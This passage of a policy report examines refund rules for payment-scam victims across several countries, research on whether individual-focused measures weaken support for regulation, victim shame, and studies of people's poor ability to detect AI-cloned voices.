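The usual objection to compulsory refunds is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. One British firm described a customer who buys expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and no longer checks first, because the bank will refund the money. The firm admitted it could not prove the refund rule was responsible. Consumer groups said there was no evidence of widespread moral hazard.

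Frontier Economics looked for several signs that customers had stopped taking care. One was the same people claiming repeatedly. Repeat claims became more common, but they had been rising before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards. Another was firms rejecting more claims for lack of caution. Firms rejected only 3 percent by value on these grounds, but nobody recorded such rejections before October 2024, so there is no trend to examine. Firms that found the exception hard to use may also have refunded careless customers.

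In a survey from January 2025, only 24 percent of consumers knew the refund rule existed, and about half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. People who had never heard of the refunds could hardly have become careless because of them, so a large effect in the first year was unlikely, and that year was a weak test of whether refunds make people careless. Among victims whom a bank had already refunded, 53 percent felt confident of getting their money back in future, compared with 30 percent of victims without a refund and 25 percent of people who had never been victims. As more people hear about the rule, this confidence may spread, and some people could become careless.

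Firms expected moral hazard to appear in small purchases, and scams of this kind did increase in the spring and summer of 2025. Moral hazard could explain the increase, but so could a change in criminals' tactics, and the figures cannot separate the two. A payment of £60 rarely triggers a bank's controls, and one firm called prevention for small one-off payments "almost non-existent". Some fraudsters had also begun to ask for several small payments instead of one large one.

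A related worry is that customers can pretend to be victims. Firms confirmed this in claims worth 0.5 percent of the total. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but their value grew only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. The increase came entirely from medium and large firms outside the old code. One firm said tight deadlines make a customer's first false claim hard to catch, but consumer groups replied that firms may pause the deadline to investigate.

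The rule partly addresses moral hazard through a £100 excess. The victim of a £60 purchase scam gets nothing back, so she still has a reason to check the seller, while somebody who has lost £9,000 gets nearly everything back. Firms that choose to waive the excess give up this protection. People also have reasons to avoid scams that a refund does not remove. In the regulator's survey, 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects such as distress. The regulator is right that there is no evidence of reckless consumer behaviour, but this does not show that moral hazard cannot develop.

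### Why the banks, and not the platforms?

Banks reply that they are paying for crimes that begin elsewhere. "Only the banking sector reimburses victims," UK Finance said, and it wants online and telecoms companies to take much greater responsibility. The regulator's figures support the claim that most of the fraud begins outside the banks. Cases that start on online platforms make up 69 percent of APP fraud by number and about 30 percent by value. Cases that start with calls and texts make up another 12 percent by number and 31 percent by value.

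The least-cost avoider theory supports the banks here. A platform that removes one fake advert may prevent hundreds of scams at once, while the banks have to catch each payment separately. Yet the refund rule gives no financial reason to act to the platform, which may even have earned money from the advert. Many of the people Frontier Economics consulted made this criticism. The regulator also wants technology and phone companies to do more, and plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

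But charging platforms would not justify excusing banks. Every scam payment the rule covers arrives in a British account, wherever the conversation began, and some firms let in far more of this money than others. Dividing the loss among more companies would be a better answer to the banks' complaint, but each company would then bear a smaller share and have less reason to buy expensive controls.

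Singleton (2026) objects on principle in *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Singleton argues that consumer protection laws should protect people from bad actors, and so doubts that a bank should cover the loss when a scammer tricks a customer into giving access to an account and the bank has done nothing wrong. Eight weeks earlier, Singleton's *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams* (2026) had called for banks, phone carriers, platforms and police to work together under existing laws, and warned against making scapegoats of banks that are not at fault.

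Britain holds firms liable regardless of fault. A firm with excellent controls pays the same half of the reimbursement for a given scam as a firm with poor ones, although it should face fewer scams. This will seem unfair to anyone who thinks of liability as a penalty for wrongdoing. Under the least-cost avoider theory, liability is meant to make the party with the best information spend the right amount on prevention, and a court need not decide whether that party behaved badly.

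A rule based on fault also has practical drawbacks. The victim or her representative has to find out what the bank did wrong, and the bank holds most of the evidence. A bank that already meets the required standard does not reduce what it owes in refunds by doing better. But a fault rule spares careful banks and their other customers the cost of scams the banks could not have stopped. One British fraud specialist told the consultants that there are "only so many payments you can stop". Where no affordable control exists, making the bank pay only insures customers against scams without preventing any, and not everyone will want that insurance.

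### American law

The United States still relies on the distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the source of the $50 limit, does not require a bank to refund a customer who was tricked into making a payment herself, and it places no duties on social media platforms or phone companies. Much of the current litigation is about how far the Act extends and whether other laws can cover what it leaves out.

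One dispute concerns online wire transfers, which people use for large sums such as a deposit on a house. *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (Mayer Brown, 2025) explains that courts have long applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to wires. Under Article 4A, the main question is whether the bank had commercially reasonable security and followed it in good faith. New York's attorney general sued Citibank under the stricter Electronic Fund Transfer Act after scammers broke into customers' accounts and wired money out. New York argues that a wire has three steps: the customer's account pays her bank, her bank pays the recipient's bank, and that bank credits the recipient. It argues that the Act exempts only the middle step (*Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies*, Mondaq).

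In January 2025 a federal judge let part of the claim go ahead, and other federal courts have since disagreed about the point, according to *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* by the law firm Adams and Reese. Citibank appealed, and the appeal judges seemed receptive to the bank's side at a hearing in April 2026 (Perera, 2026, *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*).

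The American Bankers Association warned that banks facing near-strict liability for wires would impose tight limits, raise fees or stop offering online wires (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Britain's first year is only partly reassuring, because although Faster Payments kept growing, the British rule caps each refund at £85,000 and splits the cost between two firms. Even a complete victory for New York would not help Ruth, because that case concerns transfers that customers did not make themselves.

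A second New York suit concerns the design of Zelle, a payment system that lets Americans send money to each other almost instantly. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. The attorney general alleges that the operator left out critical safety features and so allowed criminals to steal more than $1 billion. New York sued in August 2025, after the CFPB had dropped a similar case under the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025).

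On 20 July 2026 a state judge let nearly all of New York's claims against Zelle's operator proceed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud* (2026) reported that the judge found the state had adequately alleged that the operator put growth and convenience ahead of safety, despite objections from its partner banks. At this stage the court had to decide only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The operator planned to appeal. If New York wins, the company will pay because it was at fault in how it built the system, whereas Britain reached the same result through regulation.

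Victims who sue their own banks have had mixed results. A 76-year-old PNC Bank customer lost $390,000 to a scam involving a fake antivirus bill and gold coin purchases. The bank argues that it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has let the case proceed (Place, 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*). A federal judge in New York threw out a suit by a Texan who accused Citibank of ignoring red flags while a romance scam took nearly $4 million from family trusts (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*). Such lawsuits are slow, and few people who have lost $9,400 would find one worth the cost.

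Federal enforcement once made payment companies cover some fraud losses. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, to pay customers $175 million and improve its fraud prevention (Rust, 2026, *Statement for the Record*, for the Consumer Federation of America). The CFPB issued the order because Block had failed to investigate unauthorised transactions and had weak fraud detection. The order did not create a general right to a refund for people who had sent money themselves.

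### The European Union, Singapore and Australia

On 15 October 2026 the European Court of Justice ruled that banks must immediately refund unauthorised payments to victims of phishing, in which a fake message or website gets a customer to reveal her login details. The bank must pay even if it suspects gross negligence, but may then claim the money back if it can prove it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026). A customer who has lost her savings therefore has the money while the dispute continues.

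Many Belgian banks had been investigating before refunding customers. Two weeks after the ruling, Belgium's consumer protection minister said that some banks' contracts set stricter conditions for refunds than the law allows (*Banks called out for strict phishing refund laws*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A customer who believes such a clause might never claim a refund, so the clause can leave her with the loss even if a court would not enforce it.

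The European Union has been moving part of the way towards Britain's approach to APP fraud. In November 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation under which a bank would refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as that bank. This rule would not cover a customer deceived by a call from a fake daughter. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks for the resulting refunds, which would answer part of the British banks' complaint.

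Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, assigns losses by fault and includes phone companies. It covers phishing scams in which the criminal obtains the victim's details and makes the transfer. Banks have duties such as sending instant payment alerts and blocking risky transactions for 12 hours after a customer sets up a new digital security token. Phone companies must filter out texts that contain known malicious links. If the bank fails in a duty, it bears the loss. If the bank meets its duties but the phone company does not, the phone company pays. If both comply, the customer bears the loss.

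The framework leaves out victims who approve the payment themselves. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, covers some of them by letting the police order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe that a scam is under way. British bank staff sometimes spend hours on the phone with such customers without persuading them. Unlike a refund, an order can prevent the loss, but it also overrides the decision of an adult who may be right.

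Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. It requires companies in designated industries to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with fines that can reach about A$50 million. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms as the first industries to designate. The Act gives victims no automatic refund. They can seek compensation from a company, but the outcome depends on showing that it failed in its duties.

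The table compares the approaches, with the European entry for APP fraud reflecting the agreement of 2025.

| | Customer tricked into paying | Somebody else uses the customer's account | Platforms and phone companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Refund up to £85,000, shared between two firms | Bank usually refunds | No share of refunds |
| United States | Usually the customer's loss | Loss usually limited to $50 after prompt notice; online wires disputed | No share of refunds |
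| European Union | Refund if the fraudster posed as the bank | Immediate refund | Platforms repay banks if they knowingly left fraud online |
| Singapore | Customer's loss; police can restrict the account | Phishing losses fall on whichever company failed in its duties, otherwise on the customer | Phone companies pay if they failed and the bank did not |
| Australia | Compensation if a company failed in its duties | Bank usually refunds | Same duties in outline as banks |

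Singapore and Australia come closest to what Singleton wants, since a company that has met its duties does not pay. This also makes it more important that the duties are written well. A phone company that filters every known malicious link has complied, even if criminals have moved on to links nobody has reported yet.

Ruth would have a good chance of a full refund only in Britain. In Australia she could complain about her bank, the receiving bank and the phone network, but she would need to show that one of them had failed to meet its obligations. The company whose service cloned her daughter's voice would bear none of her loss under British, American, European or Singaporean payment rules, and it is not in one of the industries that Australia chose to cover first.

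## Whether blaming individuals weakens support for regulation

Critics who say that financial education draws attention away from causes institutions control make different claims. Some mean that companies talk about individual mistakes to avoid regulation. Others mean that such talk lowers public support for regulation, or that it leads legislatures to write fewer rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could run such a campaign without changing anyone's mind, and lawmakers could pass a rule even if voters lost interest in it.

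### The case that individual-level measures distract

Behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent about twenty years looking for ways to help people save more, eat better and use less energy. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they argued that much research of this kind, including their own, was misguided. Using the "i-frame" means looking for the causes of a problem in individuals, while using the "s-frame" means looking for them in rules and institutions.

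They complain that individual-level measures achieve little. Many of these measures are nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any option. DellaVigna and Linos, whose work they cite, analysed all 126 randomised trials run by two large American "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for nudges in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70 percent of the gap.

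Their more serious complaint is that such measures weaken support for stronger ones, and they give several psychological reasons to expect this. People find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once. They also treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out, so a neighbour who gives Ruth 80 percent of the blame has only 20 percent left for two banks, a phone network and a voice-cloning company. People who have taken one step against a danger tend to worry less about it. For example, American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change supported government climate policy less than other farmers. And when people explain what somebody did, they usually overrate character and underrate circumstances.

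Dividing blame this way is a mistake in Ruth's case, because she and the receiving bank could each have prevented the whole loss. But general habits of mind are weak evidence about any particular policy, since people overcome them often enough that legislatures have passed smoking bans and limits on card fees.

### What companies have paid for

The best evidence that companies promote individual responsibility comes from outside finance. From the 1950s, drinks and packaging companies funded Keep America Beautiful, a campaign against litter. Its best-known advert ended "People start pollution. People can stop it." The same industries have lobbied against limits on plastic, and ten American states now forbid cities to ban plastic bags. The oil company BP promoted the personal carbon footprint with an online calculator that nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Next Big Idea Club's *The Clever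 Corporate Sleight of Hand*, a summary of Chater and Loewenstein's later book, adds that the car industry popularised the idea of jaywalking, which blames pedestrians for road deaths.

There is better evidence of what companies paid for than of why they paid for it. BP may have wanted to delay a carbon tax, improve its image, or both. The evidence of motive is stronger for the plastics industry. Journalists at National Public Radio found internal documents from the 1970s in which the industry recognised that large-scale recycling would never be profitable, but it kept promoting recycling to the public.

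In retirement saving, Chater and Loewenstein concede that they found relatively little lobbying against a return to guaranteed pensions, though they suspect that the financial industry would resist if the idea became popular. The industry pays for research on how to get workers to save more in individual accounts. This funding serves the industry's interests, as sponsoring school courses serves the interests of banks, but neither proves that the sponsor fears a particular rule.

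### An energy nudge and a carbon tax

In 2017 Richard Thaler, the economist who wrote *Nudge* with the law professor Cass Sunstein, remarked that the only source cited for the worry about distraction was a newspaper opinion piece by Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts how David Hagmann and Emily Ho noticed the same gap and designed a test with Loewenstein. The team published six experiments in 2019.

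In the first, 201 people read online about two policies, a nudge and a carbon tax. The nudge required large electricity suppliers to enrol customers in green energy plans, which customers could leave. The tax was $40 on each ton of carbon emissions. Participants then imagined that they were policymakers. Half, chosen at random, could introduce the tax or do nothing, and the other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

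People could choose the nudge without giving up the tax. Even so, 70 percent of the first group chose the tax, compared with only 55 percent of the second group, including those who chose both.

Later experiments varied the policies, the wording and the order of the questions. The table gives the percentage of participants who supported the tax. Some experiments compared people who could choose only the tax with people who could also choose a nudge. Others compared people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the nudge first.

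| Policy and participants | Tax alone or first | With a nudge, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70 | 55 |
| Carbon tax, same wording repeated | 72 | 63 |
| Carbon tax, with its cost to households spelled out | 46 | 38 |
| Carbon tax, costs spelled out, new participants | 45 | 26 |
| Carbon tax, but with a retirement nudge | 44 | 44 |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 61 | 43 |
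| Larger Social Security, order varied | 59 | 41 |
| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 76 | 59 |
| Larger Social Security, public policy graduates | 64 | 54 |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 70 | 60 |

The retirement nudge in the fifth row had no effect on support for the carbon tax because it dealt with a different problem. This rules out the explanation that people simply dislike passing two policies at once. In all nine comparisons where the nudge and the tax dealt with the same problem, support for the tax was lower with the nudge. Four of those differences were not statistically significant, but chance alone would rarely push all nine in the same direction.

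The Social Security rows are the closest to household finance. The nudge required large employers to enrol workers automatically in a 401(k) at 8 percent of pay but let workers opt out. The tax option raised worker and employer contributions to pay for higher public pensions. When people decided first on the nudge, the milder measure, support for expanding Social Security fell from a clear majority to a minority. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

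Support for both the carbon tax and Social Security also fell among the 641 public policy graduates, whose expertise might have made them harder to distract. More than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

#### Why the nudge displaced the tax

Participants seem to have hoped that the nudge would solve the problem with little pain. In the first experiment they rated the nudge 3.23 out of 5 for effectiveness and the tax 3.16, although the tax would cut emissions far more. They also rated the tax much more painful. Misjudging the two policies does not fully explain the result, because some people who knew that the tax would work better still dropped it when the nudge was available.

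The final experiment, with 757 people in four groups, tested ways to undo the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent among those who decided on it first and 60 percent among those who decided on the nudge first. A third group also saw the nudge first, but learned that its total effect was small and that most emissions came from other sources, and 72 percent of them supported the tax. The last group learned instead that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 73 percent of them supported the tax.

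Support for the nudge was only slightly lower among people who learned the true size of its effect (79 percent) than among those who did not (82 percent). If this holds for financial education, a bank or ministry could offer a course, admit that it is likely to change few people, and lose little support for either the course or stricter rules. Organisers seeking funding for a course may be reluctant to admit this.

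The experiments provide only limited evidence about blame, because participants were neither blamed for climate change nor taught a skill. They made a hypothetical decision minutes after reading about the policies and were not asked again a month later. The "nudge" was also a rule for electricity companies, so it was as much a milder system-level measure as an individual-level one. The results show that a cheap remedy can draw support away from a costly one for the same problem, but not that competence framing does so.

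### Evidence closer to blame

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues propose that individual and systemic views of a problem compete for people's limited attention. *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein's reply to critics, summarises two further studies from this line of work, on climate change, obesity and saving for retirement. People who had read about individual solutions were more likely to propose such solutions themselves and to hold individuals, rather than governments, responsible for causing and solving the problem. They also favoured charities that run education programmes over charities that lobby for reform.

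That last result is close to Willis's claim about financial education, though the participants read about solutions and did not take a course. A study of advice to working women, which Joyce He and Sonia Kang describe in a commentary on Chater and Loewenstein's article, is closer still to competence framing. The "lean in" message encourages women to overcome bias at work through their own ambition and assertiveness. According to He and Kang, people who encountered this message came to believe more strongly that women can and should close the gender gap themselves, and this undermined support for changing the system. Telling customers to be more alert to scams is similar, because it asks the people at risk to make up for what others do to them.

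Studies of environmental behaviour give a more mixed picture. Werfel asked a randomly chosen group of Japanese households to report what they did to save energy, and they then supported a carbon tax less than other households did. Those who reported more actions supported it even less. Truelove and colleagues found mixed results for recycling policy. Maki and colleagues combined the available studies and found that encouraging one green action slightly reduced support for environmental policies but raised people's intentions to take other green actions. The drop in support was well short of the 15 to 19 points in some of the carbon tax experiments.

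Critics also cite opposite results. After England introduced a charge for plastic bags, support for other plastic charges grew. Chater and Loewenstein reply that the bag charge is itself a rule, so the case shows one rule increasing support for others. The same reply applies to a study in which people who read about solar geoengineering, a drastic scheme for cooling the planet, became more willing to support a carbon tax. Newell and Vigouroux raise a better objection, suggesting that learning how personal actions add up can motivate people to support collective ones. Chater and Loewenstein find this persuasive. For example, a scam workshop that explained how one bank can open hundreds of accounts for criminals might well leave people angrier with the bank.

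For AI, the evidence is about whom people blame. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment on the wording people use about AI. The survey asked who is responsible when, for instance, a student copies a wrong answer from an AI system into homework. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a worker more responsible for a team's harmful mistake when the teammate is an AI system rather than another person. Neither experiment tested whether blaming the user makes people less willing to regulate the company.

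In the survey reported in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought existing European rules went far enough, while knowing about the rules did not by itself lead to support. Framing AI risks as a matter of user competence could therefore reduce support if it persuaded people that current rules are adequate and that users are the weak point. The survey shows only which opinions go together, so it cannot establish that this happens.

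### Whether legislatures write fewer rules

Sunstein thinks the worry is groundless. In a commentary on the original article, he wrote that he had worked in or with governments on well over 2,000 regulations and knew of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals had stopped a systemic one. He added that behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for nudges would not be among even a hundred reasons he could list for slow progress on climate change. He suspects that measures aimed at individuals usually make systemic ones more likely, because a label or a warning alerts officials to a problem. Sunstein (2023) also argued in the *Administrative Law Review* that the worry has no empirical support.

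That goes too far if it covers public opinion, where the experiments provide some support. Sunstein dismisses them as surveys from which "nothing follows" about real legislation. Lawmaking does involve committees, lobbyists and budgets, which the surveys don't capture. But elected officials also care what voters think, and a fall from 59 to 41 percent would worry a bill's sponsor.

Chater and Loewenstein reply that other senior policymakers have told them of cases where the promise of a nudge weakened support for a larger reform. They do not name the cases, so both sides are relying on recollections. They also concede that distraction is not among the main causes of inaction on climate change. They worry that policymakers adopt individual-level measures in the hope of avoiding a harder choice, and that officials and researchers have limited time. Work on a savings website, for example, leaves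 an official less time to work on a rule about fees.

Thaler makes a different objection. He doubts that automatic enrolment kept employers from returning to guaranteed pensions, because almost no private firm was setting up new ones anyway. A nudge can only distract from a reform that had some chance of happening. His favourite example combines a nudge with regulation. British law made employers offer a workplace pension and enrol their staff, with minimum contributions that rose from 1 percent of pay to 8 percent. More than 17 million workers joined the national scheme, and about 8 percent of people opted out. Chater and Loewenstein consider the duty on employers the important part. According to Thaler, though, the right to opt out helped to persuade legislators to support the law, which suggests that a nudge can also make a rule easier to pass.

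The philosopher Joseph Heath defends individual-level measures for a reason unrelated to distraction. He notes that governments may leave people to make their own choices out of respect for their freedom. He thinks this is a good reason for caution about regulating diet but not pollution, which harms others. In household finance, how much a worker saves is more like diet, while a scam or a hidden fee is more like pollution. Refunding Ruth would not limit anybody's freedom, although delaying her payment would limit hers a little.

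Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, argues that people need skills to protect themselves because regulation always lags behind technology, since a platform can change its software overnight. This is a strong argument for teaching people about cloned voices now, and Chater and Loewenstein's doubts about how well such teaching works do not fully refute it. But it leaves open how long people should have to rely on these skills before governments regulate.

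There is still little direct evidence about the effect on laws, and single cases such as the Texas payday-loan rules are not enough to answer the question. American states began requiring schools to teach personal finance in different years, so a study could check whether states with the requirement then passed fewer limits on payday loans or bank fees than states still without it. This would test the claim about law in the field where Willis first made it.

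### What shame does to victims

Blame also affects fraud victims and, through them, what institutions learn about the fraud. In 2026 the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, an American documentary series, interviewed 58 people in the United States who had lost money to online scams (Fortune, *Reported scams reach high of $15.9 billion*, 2026). A widower whom the reporters call Simon lost $800,000 to someone who posed as a woman named Emily. He also owed $185,000 in loans and tens of thousands of dollars in tax on the retirement savings he had withdrawn. "What a fool I was," he told the reporters. He had kept the crime from most of his family.

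All 58 said they had felt alone and confused. Many said friends and relatives had ridiculed them or police had dismissed them. Several had thought about suicide and two had attempted it. The 58 included doctors, IT professionals and academics with advanced degrees, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the losses. Only one got any money back, through a settlement with her bank.

These interviews are good evidence of how victims suffer but weaker evidence of why. The reporters did not compare people who had seen scam-awareness campaigns with people who had not, so Simon might have felt foolish even without the banks' leaflets. The most ashamed victims also probably never agreed to talk.

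Shame helps explain why official figures miss most scams. Americans reported losses of $15.9 billion to the Federal Trade Commission for 2025, 25 percent more than the roughly $12.7 billion reported for 2024. The commission estimates that real losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion, so victims would have reported about one dollar in sixteen. That estimate depends on an assumption about how many victims stay silent. Some do so because they lost little or thought the police would be useless, but the AP and FRONTLINE reporters attribute most of the silence to embarrassment.

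Regulators learn which companies let fraud through mainly from people who complain, so missing reports can hide institutional failures. Suppose one bank holds the accounts behind 1,000 romance scams, and 5 percent of the victims report them. Another bank holds the accounts behind 400 fake-shop scams, and 20 percent of those victims, who feel less ashamed, report them. The regulator receives 50 reports about the first bank and 80 about the second. It may inspect the second bank, though the first handled two and a half times as many scams.

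Reports can be useful even when police do nothing with them. The journalists used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace Simon's money to a scam compound in Myanmar. Unlike a warning leaflet, a refund gives victims a practical reason to come forward. But under Britain's rule, a victim who is too ashamed to report the scam in time loses the refund, so she bears a loss that the law would have moved to the banks.

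### Blame as evidence of where a system failed

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that institutions could learn from people who blame an AI system for harm. Scholars have often dismissed such blame as scapegoating, because a program cannot intend harm or make amends, and a company can hide behind the excuse that the algorithm decided. Killoran and Park agree that only people and institutions can be responsible, but argue that an accusation against a machine still shows where something went wrong. They sort such accusations into three types.

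| What people say about the system | Type of blame | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know how it works or why it did that | Ignorance | The company explained too little |
| It overruled them, or they could not change the result | Diminished control | The design took decisions away from people |
| It should never be allowed to do this | Condemnation | The product crossed a moral or safety limit |

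Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict led the company to refuse care that doctors had approved. They say the company knew 90 percent of the tool's decisions were wrong and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the allegations were true, about 900 of every 1,000 refusals would be wrong, but fewer than ten patients would appeal. A company that looked only at appeals would think the tool almost perfect, because patients' silence would hide its mistakes, much as victims' silence hides scams.

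The scheme draws on earlier research, but Killoran and Park present it as a proposal. They do not test whether sorting complaints this way finds failures that an ordinary investigation would miss. An angry public can also be wrong about the facts, so an accusation is a reason to examine a system but does not prove that it failed.

Their idea could also apply to people who blame themselves, a case they do not discuss. Ruth might say that she had no idea a voice could be copied from a few seconds of video, that her bank gave her no way to recall the payment, or that nobody should be able to clone a stranger's voice without consent. These complaints point to the platform's poor explanation, the bank's design and a missing limit on the product. If she says only that she was a fool, her bank can record that a customer ignored a warning, and her complaint will not mention the nine-day-old account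 that received her money.

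## Scam-awareness campaigns and fraud made with AI

Ruth could have found plenty of advice about cloned voices before her phone rang. Banks, government agencies, social media platforms and AI companies all run campaigns against scams, and much of their recent material covers deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI. Some of the advice is to notice when a voice or face is fake, and some is to check the request, however genuine the caller sounds. Experiments provide little evidence that people can notice fakes.

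### What the campaigns tell people to do

*Deepfake Media Scams* (2025) is a short infographic from the FBI and the foundation of the American Bankers Association (ABA), a trade body. It advises readers to check whether a person on video blinks "too much or too little", whether the hair and teeth look real, and whether the voice is "flat or unnatural". It also advises them to agree codewords with their families, check requests through phone numbers they trust, and limit the photos and voice clips they post. It lists the FBI, the victim's bank and the local police as places to report a loss, but does not cover what banks, phone companies or voice-cloning services should do.

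In the same month OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a training programme with AARP, an American organisation for older people. *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) advises older people to "pause, think, and ask". Asking means showing a suspicious message to ChatGPT as a "second pair of eyes", though OpenAI adds that the chatbot does not replace personal judgement. A $2 million fund that OpenAI launched in 2024 with Microsoft's support had already paid for similar training. In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention any duty of its own to keep criminals from using its products.

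The Elder Justice Coordinating Council, a group of US government agencies, ran its Never Ever campaign from 15 to 26 June 2026. Mehta (2026) explained the campaign's message to bankers in *A national campaign to fight impostor scams targeting seniors*. A government agency will never tell anyone to move money to a "safe" account or to pay immediately in gift cards or cryptocurrency, so such a request is a warning sign. The council supplied graphics, radio scripts and an optional tracker to measure engagement. Mehta asked banks to share the material and teach front-line staff the signs of a scam, but described no duty to stop a payment or refund it.

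Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, pays for scam-awareness campaigns with a banks' federation in Brazil, a consumer agency in Mexico and the police cybercrime centre in India. Its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) also reports that the company removed 159 million scam adverts in 2025. Meta has a voluntary target for advertisers whose identity it has verified to bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent. It has also signed a voluntary accord against scams with Google, Amazon, OpenAI and others.

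Two organisations did connect their advice to institutional duties. The FCC, the American telephone regulator, told people to hang up on anyone who asks for money, and said in the same notice that it was holding phone companies accountable. In April 2026 it proposed a $4.5 million fine for a provider that had let through tens of thousands of fake calls. The Alliance for Retired Americans' *Stop the Scam Campaign* (2026) aimed to help older people stay safe online and to "demand stronger protections". That combination is close to what Willis and Arthur wanted from financial education.

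The other campaigns don't mention duties, but this is weak evidence that their sponsors want to hide them. A person with a frightening caller on the line needs a short instruction, and a paragraph on bank liability would get in the way. The banks' motives are also mixed. More than 2,500 American banks have joined at least one of the ABA's two main consumer campaigns, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, banks relaunch fraud-fighting education campaigns* (2025). In Britain, UK Finance leads a national campaign with the slogan "Stop, Challenge, and Protect", according to Take Five to Stop Fraud's *About us*. UK Finance also lobbies for platforms and phone companies to do more, and the ABA wants a national strategy against fraud. So the banks do talk about causes outside the customer's control, especially those that other industries control.

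### Whether people can hear a cloned voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that sells instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real recordings of the same person, the typical listener said yes every time. When one clip was a clone, the typical listener said yes for 83 percent of the pairs. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11 percent. Nobody had told these listeners, or Ruth, that some voices might be artificial.

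A separate group of 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were artificial, judged single clips. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

At those rates, a listener's suspicion is a poor warning of fraud. Suppose a family receives 100 worried calls from relatives over the years, and one comes from a scammer with a cloned voice. A listener with average skill has a 61 percent chance of suspecting the fake call, but she would also suspect about 32 of the 99 real ones. After a few false alarms, she would probably stop acting on her suspicions.

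The experiment may underestimate how well a mother can recognize a fake of her child's voice, because its listeners heard strangers' voices in clips averaging about five seconds, and longer clips were easier to judge. But a scammer can hide flaws in the fake with sobbing and a bad phone connection, and a frightened parent is not listening for flat intonation.

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to tell human voices from AI clones. Thirty young adults heard Mandarin sentences, some spoken by people and some by clones of the same people. They then listened for 12 minutes to longer recordings labelled "human" or "AI", and took the test again with new sentences. They had judged poorly before the training and improved only minimally. After it, however, recordings of their brain activity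 showed different responses to human and cloned voices within a fraction of a second. Yang and colleagues therefore hope that better training could teach people to use differences they already register. A study with 30 participants and one short session cannot rule that out, but no scam-awareness campaign offers even that much practice.

Evidence on video is more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling real photographs of faces from artificial ones, and only slightly better than that with videos of people talking. In one large study of fabricated political speeches, viewers were right at least 80 percent of the time, but the speakers were famous politicians whose manner they knew.

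The American Bankers Association says in *The Fight Against Fraud* that scams are getting "harder and harder for consumers to detect". This is hard to reconcile with advice to look for flaws in a caller's teeth. Willis objected that financial products change faster than the lessons about them. The objection is stronger for scams made with AI, since a software update can remove the flaw that a leaflet describes.

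A family password works however good the voice clone is, and so does ringing back on a known number. Age UK, a British charity for older people, warns in *AI scams* that three seconds of audio can be enough to copy a voice, and recommends agreeing a "safe phrase" and never sharing it. Neither Barrington's nor Yang's team tested such rules, and people may forget a phrase they agreed two years earlier.

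Some frauds give the victim no chance to use what awareness campaigns teach. Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* reports evidence from National Trading Standards, a British enforcement body, about criminals who begin with a "lifestyle survey" by phone. They collect personal and financial details, clone the voice of the person who answered, and use it to set up direct debits, without ever calling the victim's family. The victim's only mistake was to answer a survey, and the companies that accepted the voice as proof of identity or consent were better placed to stop the fraud.

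### How long a short lesson lasts

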